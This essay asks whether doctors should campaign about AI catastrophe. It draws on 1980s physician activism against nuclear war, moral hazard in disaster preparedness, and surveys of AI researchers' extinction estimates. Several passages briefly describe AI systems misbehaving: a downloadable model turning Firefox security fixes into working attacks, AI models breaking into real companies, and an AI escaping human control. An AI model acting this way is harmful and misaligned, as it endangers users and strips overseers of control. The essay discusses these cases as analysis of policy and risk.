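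Evidence from open-weight models suggests that the buffer is now between three and eight months. That is long enough to fix a known software flaw but, as WannaCry showed, it may not be long enough for everyone to install the fix. Even the 100 Days Mission's target for developing a new vaccine is longer than three months. So Toner's strategy works best when people use the buffer to finish preparations they began long before it.

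AI also makes some adaptation riskier. Firefox's programmers publish security fixes for the web browser before users receive the update, and anyone who studies a fix can work out the flaw it repairs. A report listed by Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, and did so for six Firefox releases. Security fixes still work, but programmers have to get them to users much faster.

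Bernardi and colleagues don't ask people to choose between the two approaches. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call adaptation a "crucial complement" to measures that change what AI systems can do. They sort adaptation by when it takes effect. For a cyberattack on a power station, a government could:

- discourage people from attempting it, for example by catching and punishing those who do (avoidance)
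- make the station's controls harder to break into, so that the attack fails (defence)
- provide backup generators, so that a successful attack hurts fewer people (remedy)

Avoidance and defence are primary prevention in public health terms, because they stop the harm before anyone is hurt, whereas remedy comes afterwards. The dispute between restriction and resilience is therefore mostly about where to prevent a catastrophe, at AI companies or at infrastructure such as power stations. A doctor could accept the whole medical argument and still spend most of the money on protecting infrastructure.

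### Harms that nobody survives

Adaptation depends on trial and error, which Bostrom argued cannot work for extinction. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence respond to the case for resilience by arguing that nobody would be left to adapt. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz writes that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will probably die, and that nobody should build one until the risk is far lower.

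The reply is much stronger for loss of control than for misuse. A dangerous ability becomes easier to misuse as it spreads, so the first company to develop it may do no harm, and everyone else gets a few months' notice. An AI system that nobody could control would be dangerous from the start, even if only the first and perhaps most careful company had built one. There would be no adaptation buffer, and how quickly open-weight models catch up would hardly matter, because the catastrophe could happen before they did.

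Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the premise. They expect people to keep control by ordinary means, such as limiting what an AI system can access and auditing what it does, and they don't think AI abilities will suddenly exceed what those means can control. If they are right, there will be survivable failures to learn from. But they acknowledge that this is only the outcome they consider most likely. Even someone who thinks they are probably right might find a ban worthwhile, because the outcome would be so much worse if they are wrong.

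A needless ban on superintelligence would also be easier to correct than a failure to ban it if the danger was real. Patients would lose some years of better medicine, but a later government could lift the ban, whereas no later government could do anything after a catastrophe. Critics of a ban answer that it may be hard to lift, because a state that has gained the power to inspect every cabinet of chips and restrict research may want to keep it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments that neglect resilience will end up with such powers anyway, because unprepared officials will eventually have to resort to extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

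## Does preparing for a catastrophe make it more likely?

In the early 1980s some doctors argued that medical plans for nuclear war were harmful as well as useless, because a government that thought its people could survive a nuclear war would be readier to risk one. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because they expect protection from the consequences. If moral hazard applies to AI, emergency plans and vaccine stockpiles could lead to deaths even if they worked as intended.

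### Aspirin for smokers

In *The Family Physician and Nuclear War*, Brody (1982) asked fellow doctors to imagine a government that encouraged people to smoke, eat more saturated fat and avoid exercise. The government then wanted doctors to hand out four aspirin a day under the slogan "You Can Survive Coronary Disease". The aspirin might save a few people, but doctors who joined in would lend their authority to a policy that killed many more.

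Brody advised doctors to refuse all local planning for a nuclear attack. He argued that the gaps in the plans would then be obvious, and leaders would have to assume that any nuclear exchange would kill an unacceptable number of civilians. If doctors cooperated, the government might feel safer, take more military risks and put less effort into arms control. He gave no evidence that leaders had ever reacted this way. He admitted that refusing sounds terrible, but thought it justified where planning for a disaster could make it more likely. He also thought the plans would save hardly anyone.

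The American College of Physicians' *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War* (1982) also called medical planning for nuclear war futile. But it urged doctors to learn to treat blast, radiation and burn injuries in case of a reactor or weapon accident. That training would also make them more useful after a single nuclear explosion, so in practice the College was preparing them for a small attack.

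### The hospitals that refused

The most public refusals concerned wounded soldiers, not civilians. In 1980 the Pentagon set up the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System to care for troops flown home from a large war overseas. Military hospitals in the United States had about 300,000 beds at the end of the Second World War and 18,000 by 1982, according to the Association of the United States Army's *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care*. The Pentagon wanted civilian hospitals to promise 50,000 more.

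Under the contract described in *The Hospital Response* (Coleman, 1982), each hospital would take part in a yearly exercise and provide 50 to 80 beds at its normal charges in a national emergency. Until then, it could use the beds as usual. PSR campaigned against the system, and several Californian hospitals stayed out.

| Who refused | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of the Valley Hospital, Napa | October 1981, after first agreeing | Leaders increasingly accepted nuclear war as "rational" |
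| Sisters of Mercy of Burlingame, for their hospitals | December 1981 | A conventional war would escalate to nuclear weapons |
| University of California, for its five main hospitals | December 1981 | State privacy law, and its own emergency programmes |
| Mary's Help Hospital, Daly City | By August 1982, after first agreeing | The public might think doctors could cope with a nuclear attack |

The Pentagon said it was planning for a conventional war. Its health chief, John Moxley, weakened that claim in May 1981 by saying planners had to consider possible escalation to tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Even so, the system could work only if American hospitals were still standing, and doctors could then treat many of the wounded. Brody's argument about futile plans therefore didn't fit the system well, and he said in a footnote that he was not criticising it so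 far as it covered only soldiers wounded abroad.

PSR also argued that the beds were unnecessary. It counted 112,000 beds already available to the military, according to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982), and 50,000 more would bring the total above the 153,000 American casualties in 15 years of the Vietnam War. But planners feared a war in Europe that would produce casualties much faster than Vietnam had. A government audit, GAO's *Implementation of a Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System Should Be Suspended* (1979), found basic problems in the report on which the Pentagon had based its plan.

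The boycott failed. By March 1982, 433 hospitals had promised nearly 36,000 beds, and both the American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association supported the system. Lorenzen (1988) reports in *A Study to Develop a Conceptual Outline of an Integrated CONUS Medical Mobilization Plan* that the system had 63,323 beds when it ended in January 1986. Its replacement, the National Disaster Medical System, also covered disasters at home. Koop (1983) had explained in *Partnership for Preparedness*, a speech he gave as surgeon general, that its planners had in mind a major California earthquake as well as a war. With so many hospitals taking part, no leader had to face the obvious gap in care that Brody was counting on, so the boycott did not test his prediction.

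### Enough shovels

The government's civil defense plans raised the question more directly. President Reagan's directive *US Civil Defense Policy* (February 1982) set a goal that about 80 per cent of Americans should survive a nuclear attack if they had warning and time to leave the cities. An 80 per cent survival figure had been circulating since a 1976 government computer simulation, whose designers had assumed it rather than calculated it. The Harvard Crimson reported that officials planned to move 145 million people away from 450 likely targets.

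Some officials talked as if nuclear war were survivable. Time's *Dig a Hole* quotes Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official responsible for nuclear forces, who advised people to dig a hole, cover it with doors and pile earth on top. He said everyone would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around". His colleague Richard Perle told senators that preparing for an attack didn't mean doing less to prevent one.

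Contrary to Brody, Reagan's directive claimed that civil defence would make war less likely. An enemy who expected most Americans to survive would find it harder to threaten them, and would take American threats of retaliation more seriously. The US Office of Technology Assessment set out both theories in a 1979 study, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, but didn't measure either effect. Evacuating cities in a crisis might also lead the other side to think an attack was coming and strike first.

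This time, the opponents largely won. Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982) reports that by November 1982 the government had approved fewer than 400 of more than 3,000 local evacuation plans, and that Cambridge, Massachusetts, had led a series of cities and counties in rejecting theirs. Congress cut the civil defence budget from the $252 million Reagan wanted to $152.3 million, according to Kiser's *Crisis Relocation and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986). In Britain, twenty Labour-run councils had refused to join a national civil defence exercise by July 1982.

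This history cannot show whether the cuts made war less likely. Governments tend to spend more on shelters when they already fear a war, as Kennedy did during the Berlin crisis of 1961. If shelters and crises often came together, the crises might have caused the shelters.

Better protection would apparently not have emboldened one leader Kiser quotes. In 1966 Harold Brown, the secretary of the Air Force, questioned the value of halving American casualties from 120 million to 60 million, because a nuclear war would still be unacceptable. If all leaders thought like Brown, civil defence would create very little moral hazard, but Jones's remarks suggest that some didn't.

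### The case for the survivors

Defenders of planning said that doctors who refused to take part were abandoning people they could save. In 1983 the California Medical Association resolved to help the state plan for a nuclear war, according to *California Medical Association on Nuclear War Preparedness* (1983), a text reproduced by the pro-civil-defence site Fort Freedom. The association said that one nuclear explosion need not lead to a full-scale war, and that even a full-scale war would probably leave pockets of people almost unhurt. It called the lack of any medical plan for them "appalling".

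William Winkler, an army general and doctor, compared soldiers to firefighters, who don't choose the fire and can't wait until it is burning to start planning. J. Alexander McMahon, the president of the American Hospital Association, said he couldn't understand how refusing to treat soldiers would deter a nuclear war. McMahon had a point, since one hospital's refusal would have at most a tiny effect on leaders' decisions, but a wounded soldier might die for lack of its beds.

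Plans can also help people whom doctors can't save. *Justification for a Nuclear Global Health Workforce* warns that a nuclear war would leave an extraordinary number of survivors with almost no pain relief. Storing morphine would prevent few deaths, so it looks nearly worthless if we count only deaths, but it would matter enormously to those patients. Some of today's anti-nuclear doctors accept part of this case. Lee and colleagues, who want doctors to campaign for disarmament, note that knowing how to manage the effects of nuclear weapons could be clinically relevant after an attack.

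### How much extra risk is too much?

The expected-loss formula shows how large the moral hazard must be before preparation does more harm than good. If preparation averts a share r of the deaths but raises the yearly chance of the catastrophe from p to p′, it does net harm only if:

p′ × (1 − r) > p, or equivalently p′ > p ÷ (1 − r)

The table assumes a 1 per cent yearly chance without preparation.

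| Share of deaths averted | Example | Chance above which preparation does net harm | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A nearly futile plan | 1.01% | 1% |
| 10% | – | 1.11% | 11% |
| 30% | – | 1.43% | 43% |
| 40% | Massachusetts officials' forecast for evacuation (The Harvard Crimson) | 1.67% | 67% |
| 63% | Covid-19 vaccines in their first year (Watson and colleagues) | 2.70% | 170% |

Brody's objection therefore gets stronger as treatment gets less effective. If a plan would avert only 1 per cent of the deaths, a rise in the chance of war from 1 per cent to just over 1.01 per cent would cancel the benefit. Nobody could detect so small a change, so neither Brody nor his opponents could show whether the plan would cause it.

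However, a leader who knew that a plan would prevent only 1 per cent of the deaths would have almost no reason to take more risk. The plan becomes dangerous when leaders believe it will prevent 40 per cent. Doctors could try to correct that mistake by joining the planning and saying publicly how few people it would save. Mary's Help Hospital evidently thought that taking part would mislead the public, whatever anyone said.

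### Seat belts, vaccines and banks

Researchers have measured moral hazard in several everyday settings. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied American car safety rules, such as compulsory seat belts in new cars. He concluded that drivers had responded by driving less carefully, and that extra deaths among pedestrians had cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) later compared American states before and after they made drivers wear belts, and found that belts saved lives overall, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving.

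People seem to adjust their behavior more when they can feel the protection working. In a study of Munich taxis, drivers whose cabs had anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply than other drivers and had about as many accidents.

Some parents worried that vaccinating their daughters against human papillomavirus (HPV), which spreads through sex and can cause cervical cancer, would lead the girls to take more sexual risks. Jena and colleagues (2015), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, compared about 21,000 vaccinated American girls with a much larger unvaccinated group. The vaccinated girls had higher rates of sexually transmitted infections before and after the vaccine, but the gap didn't widen. By contrast, studies of men who take pills to prevent HIV have found some increase in other sexually transmitted infections, though the pills prevent HIV very effectively.

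Geoengineering is closer to preparing for a global catastrophe. It would cool the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Critics fear that people who expect it to work will stop cutting emissions. Merk and colleagues (2016) gave more than 650 Germans a chance to pay for emissions cuts. Those who had learned about the particles paid more than those who had not, perhaps because the idea alarmed them.

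Andrews and colleagues (2022) ran a game in which one player, the "policymaker", could use geoengineering while the others paid to prevent a climate disaster. The others kept paying when the policymaker used it. But the policymakers expected moral hazard, meaning that the others would stop paying, so they often avoided geoengineering even though using it would have left everyone better off.

These results don't apply well to governments and companies, because a leader or company director may be able to take a risk that falls mostly on others, whereas a driver who relies too much on a seat belt may die in the crash. In 1982 the American government already had a bunker near Washington for its "indispensable" officials.

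Banks are a better comparison. When a government guarantees people's savings, customers have less reason to avoid a reckless bank, which can keep the profits from risky loans while the public covers much of the loss. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that formal deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where regulation and legal institutions were weak. Moral hazard can therefore be large among companies, even if it is usually small among drivers and patients.

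### Would AI developers take more risks?

Apparently no one has directly measured whether emergency plans or stronger biodefence make AI developers or governments more reckless. The closest dispute concerns companies' own safety plans, which mix prevention with response. Siméon Campos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that these plans overstated how well companies controlled their risks. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that a plan can commit a company to stop if its safeguards fall behind its models, and that this is a more realistic route to a pause than demanding one immediately.

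Brody's remedy looks weak for AI. He thought an obvious lack of preparation would make leaders more careful. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that governments and companies had made hardly any emergency preparations for loss of control. Developers still released more capable models afterward, though they might have moved even faster if good plans had existed.

The effect of an emergency plan for loss of control depends on when people would use it. Against an AI system that had already spread around the world, existing tools might avert very little of the harm, so the plan's benefit could be canceled if it made developers even slightly more reckless. A plan for reporting break-ins quickly is more promising because it could let people stop a dangerous system before it spread, making a catastrophe less likely as well as less damaging.

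Vaccines, masks and sewage monitoring could avert far more of the harm. They also work against natural epidemics, which won't become more common if AI companies feel safer. Suppose the yearly chance is 2 per cent for a natural pandemic and 1 per cent for a deliberate one, and both would kill the same number of people. If preparation averts 30 per cent of the deaths from either, it does net harm only if it raises the chance of a deliberate pandemic above about 2.3 per cent. If it worked only against deliberate pandemics, that threshold would be about 1.4 per cent.

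Some biodefence work can lead to attacks without making anyone overconfident. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory, though he died before trial. More research on dangerous pathogens gives more people the skills and materials for an attack, while masks and sewage monitoring do not.

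Governments could also limit moral hazard as they do with banks, which usually have to pay into deposit insurance and keep enough capital to absorb some of their own losses. An AI developer that had to pay for the emergency plan, and for any damage its models caused, would have less reason to rely on a public rescue. But a company can't pay for damage that costs more than everything it owns.

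## Do doctors have the evidence and the standing to make the case?

Doctors might have reason to campaign about AI because they know something relevant, because the public trusts them, or because their profession has a duty to speak. None of these guarantees the others. People may trust a doctor on a subject the doctor knows nothing about, and a doctor who knows a subject well may have no duty to campaign on it.

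### What doctors can know

Doctors who warned about nuclear war could study people who had lived through a nuclear attack. Since 1950, researchers in Hiroshima and Nagasaki have followed about 120,000 people, most of them survivors. They estimated each survivor's radiation dose from where the person was when the bomb exploded, then compared people with high and low doses. From this comparison, they attributed about 850 of the cancers that appeared between 1958 and 1998 to radiation. Matsubara (2023) points out in *Raising Our Voices against Nuclear War* that survivors are still contributing health data.

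No AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can study its victims. Warnings about AI rest instead on proposed mechanisms, tests such as Anthropic's simulated exercises, and forecasts. Some of this work is weak. According to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to support them.

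Doctors can fairly reply that no large nuclear war has occurred either. The Boston doctors had to extrapolate from Hiroshima to a far more powerful bomb, and the famine estimates come from computer models. But people have observed many of the effects in those estimates separately. Surgeons have treated burns, engineers have recorded the blast from weapons tests, and farmers have seen what a cold summer does to crops. In 1816, the year after the eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia, harvests failed in much of western Europe and New England.

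Doctors are in a similar position with an engineered epidemic. They have measured how diseases spread, how many patients an intensive care unit can take and how quickly a vaccine can arrive. But warnings about losing control of AI often don't specify how people would be hurt, and without that doctors can't estimate the harm.

Medical evidence can't show how likely a catastrophe is. That was also true of nuclear war in 1962, but it mattered less because most people already believed that a nuclear war was possible, and the Cuban missile crisis came less than five months after the Boston papers. Many people doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe at all, so doctors who warn about one have to rely on AI researchers to estimate how likely it is.

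### How likely do AI researchers think extinction is?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone. In a post quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), he wrote of the probability, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

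A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation carries a 10 per cent risk of death can usually cite the results of hundreds or thousands of earlier operations. Hubinger has no such record, and Shendruk objects that his figure sounds scientific without any data behind it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public is more likely to take it literally, as if an aircraft manufacturer had warned that one plane in ten would crash.

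Surveys show how widely opinions vary, but they ask different people different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked researchers for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked a larger group to name their greatest worry. *Nature* cited this second survey in its April 2026 article on warnings of AI doom. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the views of a standing panel of experts, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk.

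| Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Half said 5% or more |
| AI researchers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June to July 2024 | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| Summit attendees (*Survey of AI safety leaders*) | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
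| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | May to June 2026 | Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The results from Grace and O'Donovan are compatible, because someone may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fraud or fake news, which are already happening. The 3 per cent leaves out some closely related answers. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that another 4 per cent of answers concerned the alignment and control of AI, and 1 per cent the loss of human agency. All these answers date from mid-2024, two years before the public learned that AI models had broken into real companies.

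Each side has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability assumes they can predict the future and hides how uncertain they are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in Grace's survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the "AI-doomer" view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

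Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results from O'Donovan's team include only 4 per cent of the people it approached. O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent. The 7.6 per cent response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey. Grace's survey had 2,778 responses from about 20,000 invitations, or 14 per cent. Either survey could easily have attracted people with unusually strong views.

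Selection bias is a bigger problem in the survey of summit attendees. One commenter complained that the organisers had chosen people partly because they already agreed, then had them read memos by central figures before polling them.

Respondents also disagree widely within a single survey. Answers to Grace's question ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The figure in that title comes from putting the same question to 241 AI models. Their answers add little, because the models learned from text that people wrote, including earlier forecasts.

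Experts are more worried about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The panel most often expected this to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and hospitals could treat many of the victims. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8 per cent of the experts picked it.

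A doctor would mislead the public by saying that experts put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, or that only 3 per cent of experts take the risk seriously. Campaigners may not need a single number, because people can agree on slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI systems while disagreeing about the odds. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured doing so.

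### Do people still trust doctors?

The nuclear campaign relied on doctors' reputation for honesty, which has since declined in the United States. In Gallup's yearly poll, the share of Americans who rated doctors' honesty and ethics as high or very high fell from 77 per cent in 2020 to 53 per cent in 2024. Perlis and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Network Open*, found that the share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5 per cent in April 2020 to 40.1 per cent in January 2024. Trust is higher in Britain, where about 85 per cent of people in a 2023 Ipsos poll trusted doctors to tell the truth, compared with 9 per cent for politicians.

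Doctors are still more trusted than most people who talk about AI in public, but these polls measure trust in doctors' honesty, not in their knowledge of computers. The public has good reason to listen when a doctor says that hospitals could not treat three million people with pneumonia at once. A doctor who says that an AI system will probably escape human control has the same public trust but knows less about the subject.

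Doctors also need that trust for other things. If they make alarming forecasts about AI that turn out to be wrong, people may be less willing to believe them about vaccines. That would make an epidemic deadlier, including one that someone used AI to start.

### A duty to prevent extinction?

Kellis (2025), in *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?*, describes an imaginary Dr B, whose patients are distressed about climate change. Dr B wonders whether to stop seeing individual patients and work on threats to all of humanity. Kellis wants doctors to be able to do this within medicine, through a new specialty called "extinction medicine". Specialists would assess which threats are credible and look for ways to prevent them or reduce the suffering they cause. For many doctors it would be a second specialty, as disaster medicine is now.

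Kellis gives several reasons. Nobody can cure extinction, and it would harm every patient alive when it happened. Medicine may also add to the danger, since health care produces 4.4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and uses scarce minerals. A surgeon trains for nearly a decade before operating, while people who try to protect humanity from extinction need no training.

Kellis acknowledges that medical ethics emphasises duties to one's own patients, and that no profession has adopted a duty to prevent extinction. That emphasis is reasonable, because a patient has asked a particular doctor for help and can complain if the doctor neglects them. A duty to everyone who might ever live has no obvious limit, so a doctor could not use it to decide when to stop campaigning and go back to the clinic.

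Doctors accept some duties beyond their own patients, such as reporting infectious diseases. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, they should take part in activities that improve public health, but must treat responsibility to a patient as "paramount" while caring for that patient. Gruen and colleagues (2004), in *JAMA*, thought doctors had an obligation to act on things that directly affect their patients' health and that doctors can realistically change. They regarded work on global influences on health as an aspiration, admirable but optional.

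On that view, a doctor has no duty to campaign about superintelligence, but may well have a duty to help the local hospital prepare for a cyberattack. Signing a one-sentence statement, like the one from Physicians for AI Safety, takes hardly any time from patient care. Leaving practice to campaign full time, as Dr B is considering, is much harder to justify as a professional duty, though doctors are free to change jobs.

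Extinction medicine is also a poor fit for loss of control of AI. Kellis mentions AI only as something that could lead to deadlier weapons, and knowledge of how diseases damage the body won't help anyone shut down an AI system. That knowledge could help against engineered diseases, but specialists in infectious disease and public health already work on those.

### What the critics say

Besides its complaint about diverted attention, *AI and the falling sky*, in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that technology companies have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate about the ethics of their own products. It adds that it would be inconsistent to halt AI over the risk of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections.

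Neither objection counts for much against doctors. Most doctors don't sell AI models, so concern about conflicts of interest is a reason to include them in the debate. Members of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) can hardly be accused of ignoring nuclear weapons. The article itself recommends taking the risk of extinction seriously alongside other problems.

Researchers can test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *PNAS*, ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Those headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show whether politicians and research funders, who have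 limited time and money, neglect present harms when extinction is in the news.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026), Philip Ball thinks arguing about probabilities misses the point. In his view, the AI industry has imposed the story that its products could destroy humanity and cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and journalists then assume these men know best. Ball was dismayed at how little anyone questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

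Some of those warning about AI gave up their jobs to do so, including Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. That makes it hard to dismiss the warnings as marketing, but it doesn't refute Ball, who thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth. His criticism applies to doctors if they only repeat what AI researchers tell them, but it would be much weaker if they produced their own casualty estimates, as the Boston doctors did.

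Other doctors would rather start with the harm AI may be doing to patients now. AI researchers call the probability of an AI catastrophe "P(doom)". Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026), in *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, propose a measure that hospitals could calculate. P(harm) is the chance that a patient whose care involved a particular AI model, used in a particular way, suffers harm of at least a chosen severity within a set time. Hospitals would adjust it for how ill their patients were. If P(harm) rose, they could retrain staff or go back to an earlier version of the model.

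Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker are looking for small failures that accumulate, such as doctors accepting an AI's wrong answer or losing skills they no longer practise. They admit that the evidence for these failures is early, and they don't want to slow down useful AI. Both have ties to health technology companies. One of their concerns overlaps with catastrophic risk. If thousands of hospitals relied on the same model, a single fault could harm patients in all of them at once. A monitoring system built for everyday errors might catch such a fault early, so doctors don't always have to choose between addressing present harms and future ones.

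### Are doctors protecting their jobs?

Doctors have an obvious reason to dislike a technology that may soon do much of their work, whereas the nuclear weapons they campaigned against were no threat to their jobs. It is reasonable to suspect that self-interest influences their warnings about AI, because medical associations have a history of protecting doctors' work from competition. The American Medical Association has campaigned for years against letting nurses and other health workers do more without a doctor's supervision. In 2023, Federspiel and colleagues also made unemployment one of their main complaints about AI.

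Armitage answers that many members of Physicians for AI Safety use AI in their own work. That shows they don't oppose all AI, but it doesn't remove the suspicion, because a doctor can welcome a program that writes up notes while opposing one that sees patients alone.

Whether doctors have a conflict of interest depends on what they propose. A rule that only doctors may give a diagnosis would protect their income. A ban on training uncontrollable systems, or a requirement to report break-ins within a day, would do little to protect it. A long pause on more capable models might protect some medical jobs as a side effect, so doctors who call for one should expect to be asked about that. But their motives don't affect whether what they report is true. A hospital with 20 ventilators and 400 patients who need one has a shortage, even if the doctor who reports it is worried about being replaced.

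### Did the nuclear campaign work?

Doctors who want to copy IPPNW assume that it succeeded. Abbasi and colleagues write in their editorial that it "helped to end the Cold War arms race" by teaching politicians and the public about the medical consequences of nuclear war, and that the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize recognised this. But the prize could not have recognised the end of the arms race, which was still going on in 1985. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads a year later. The Nobel committee praised IPPNW for spreading authoritative information and raising awareness, which is a more modest achievement. Three of the editorial's 19 authors, Ira Helfand, Tilman Ruff and Arun Mitra, have been leaders of IPPNW.

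The last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, provides better evidence. In his book *Perestroika* (1987), he wrote of IPPNW that "no serious politician has the right to disregard their conclusions". He also said his "new thinking" on foreign policy had absorbed ideas from movements of doctors and scientists. But Gorbachev wanted to win over Western opinion. Praising a popular group of Western and Soviet doctors was an easy way to do that, so his actions are stronger evidence than his praise.

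In August 1985 Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests, a step IPPNW had been urging. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that doctors and scientists working across the Cold War divide had influenced several such decisions. The concentration of Soviet power helped, because a few people with access to the leadership could change policy. IPPNW had that access through Chazov, a cardiologist to Soviet leaders. In 1982 Soviet television broadcast an uncut, hour-long discussion between American and Soviet doctors about nuclear war.

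Chazov's position also damaged IPPNW's reputation for independence. In 1973 he had signed a letter attacking the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, and critics of the Nobel award said that IPPNW served Soviet propaganda. Access to leaders didn't always bring influence in the West, either. Caldicott spent more than an hour with President Reagan in December 1982 and failed to persuade him. The United States continued testing throughout the Soviet halt, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. If an AI company stopped work alone, its competitors could likewise carry on until it resumed.

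The historian Lawrence Wittner makes the broader claim in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), part of his history of the worldwide movement against the bomb, that public protest restrained governments, including Reagan's. In 1981, during huge demonstrations in Europe, Reagan offered to give up a class of medium-range missiles if the Soviet Union did the same, and the 1987 treaty achieved this. The movement also brought as many as a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982. Doctors were only one part of it, so Wittner's evidence shows little about how much difference they made on their own.

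Other scholars give protest a smaller role. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline was the main reason the Soviet Union ended the Cold War, because it could no longer afford to compete. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 also affected Gorbachev, who told Soviet television viewers that it showed what a nuclear war would be like and extended the halt in nuclear testing in the same speech. IPPNW most plausibly helped a leader who already had strong reasons to change policy.

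Medical evidence may have had a clearer effect two decades earlier, when it concerned harm that people could measure. From 1958 volunteers in St Louis collected around 300,000 baby teeth for a study first directed by a doctor, Louise Reiss. The researchers found that children born later in the 1950s had absorbed more strontium-90, a radioactive substance in the fallout from bomb tests. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked Americans to support a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, and spoke of children with "cancer in their bones". The Cuban missile crisis had given him other reasons to want the treaty, but parents had measurements from children's teeth and didn't have to rely on a forecast. The closest equivalents for AI are deaths during cyberattacks on hospitals and errors by clinical AI, which doctors can already count.
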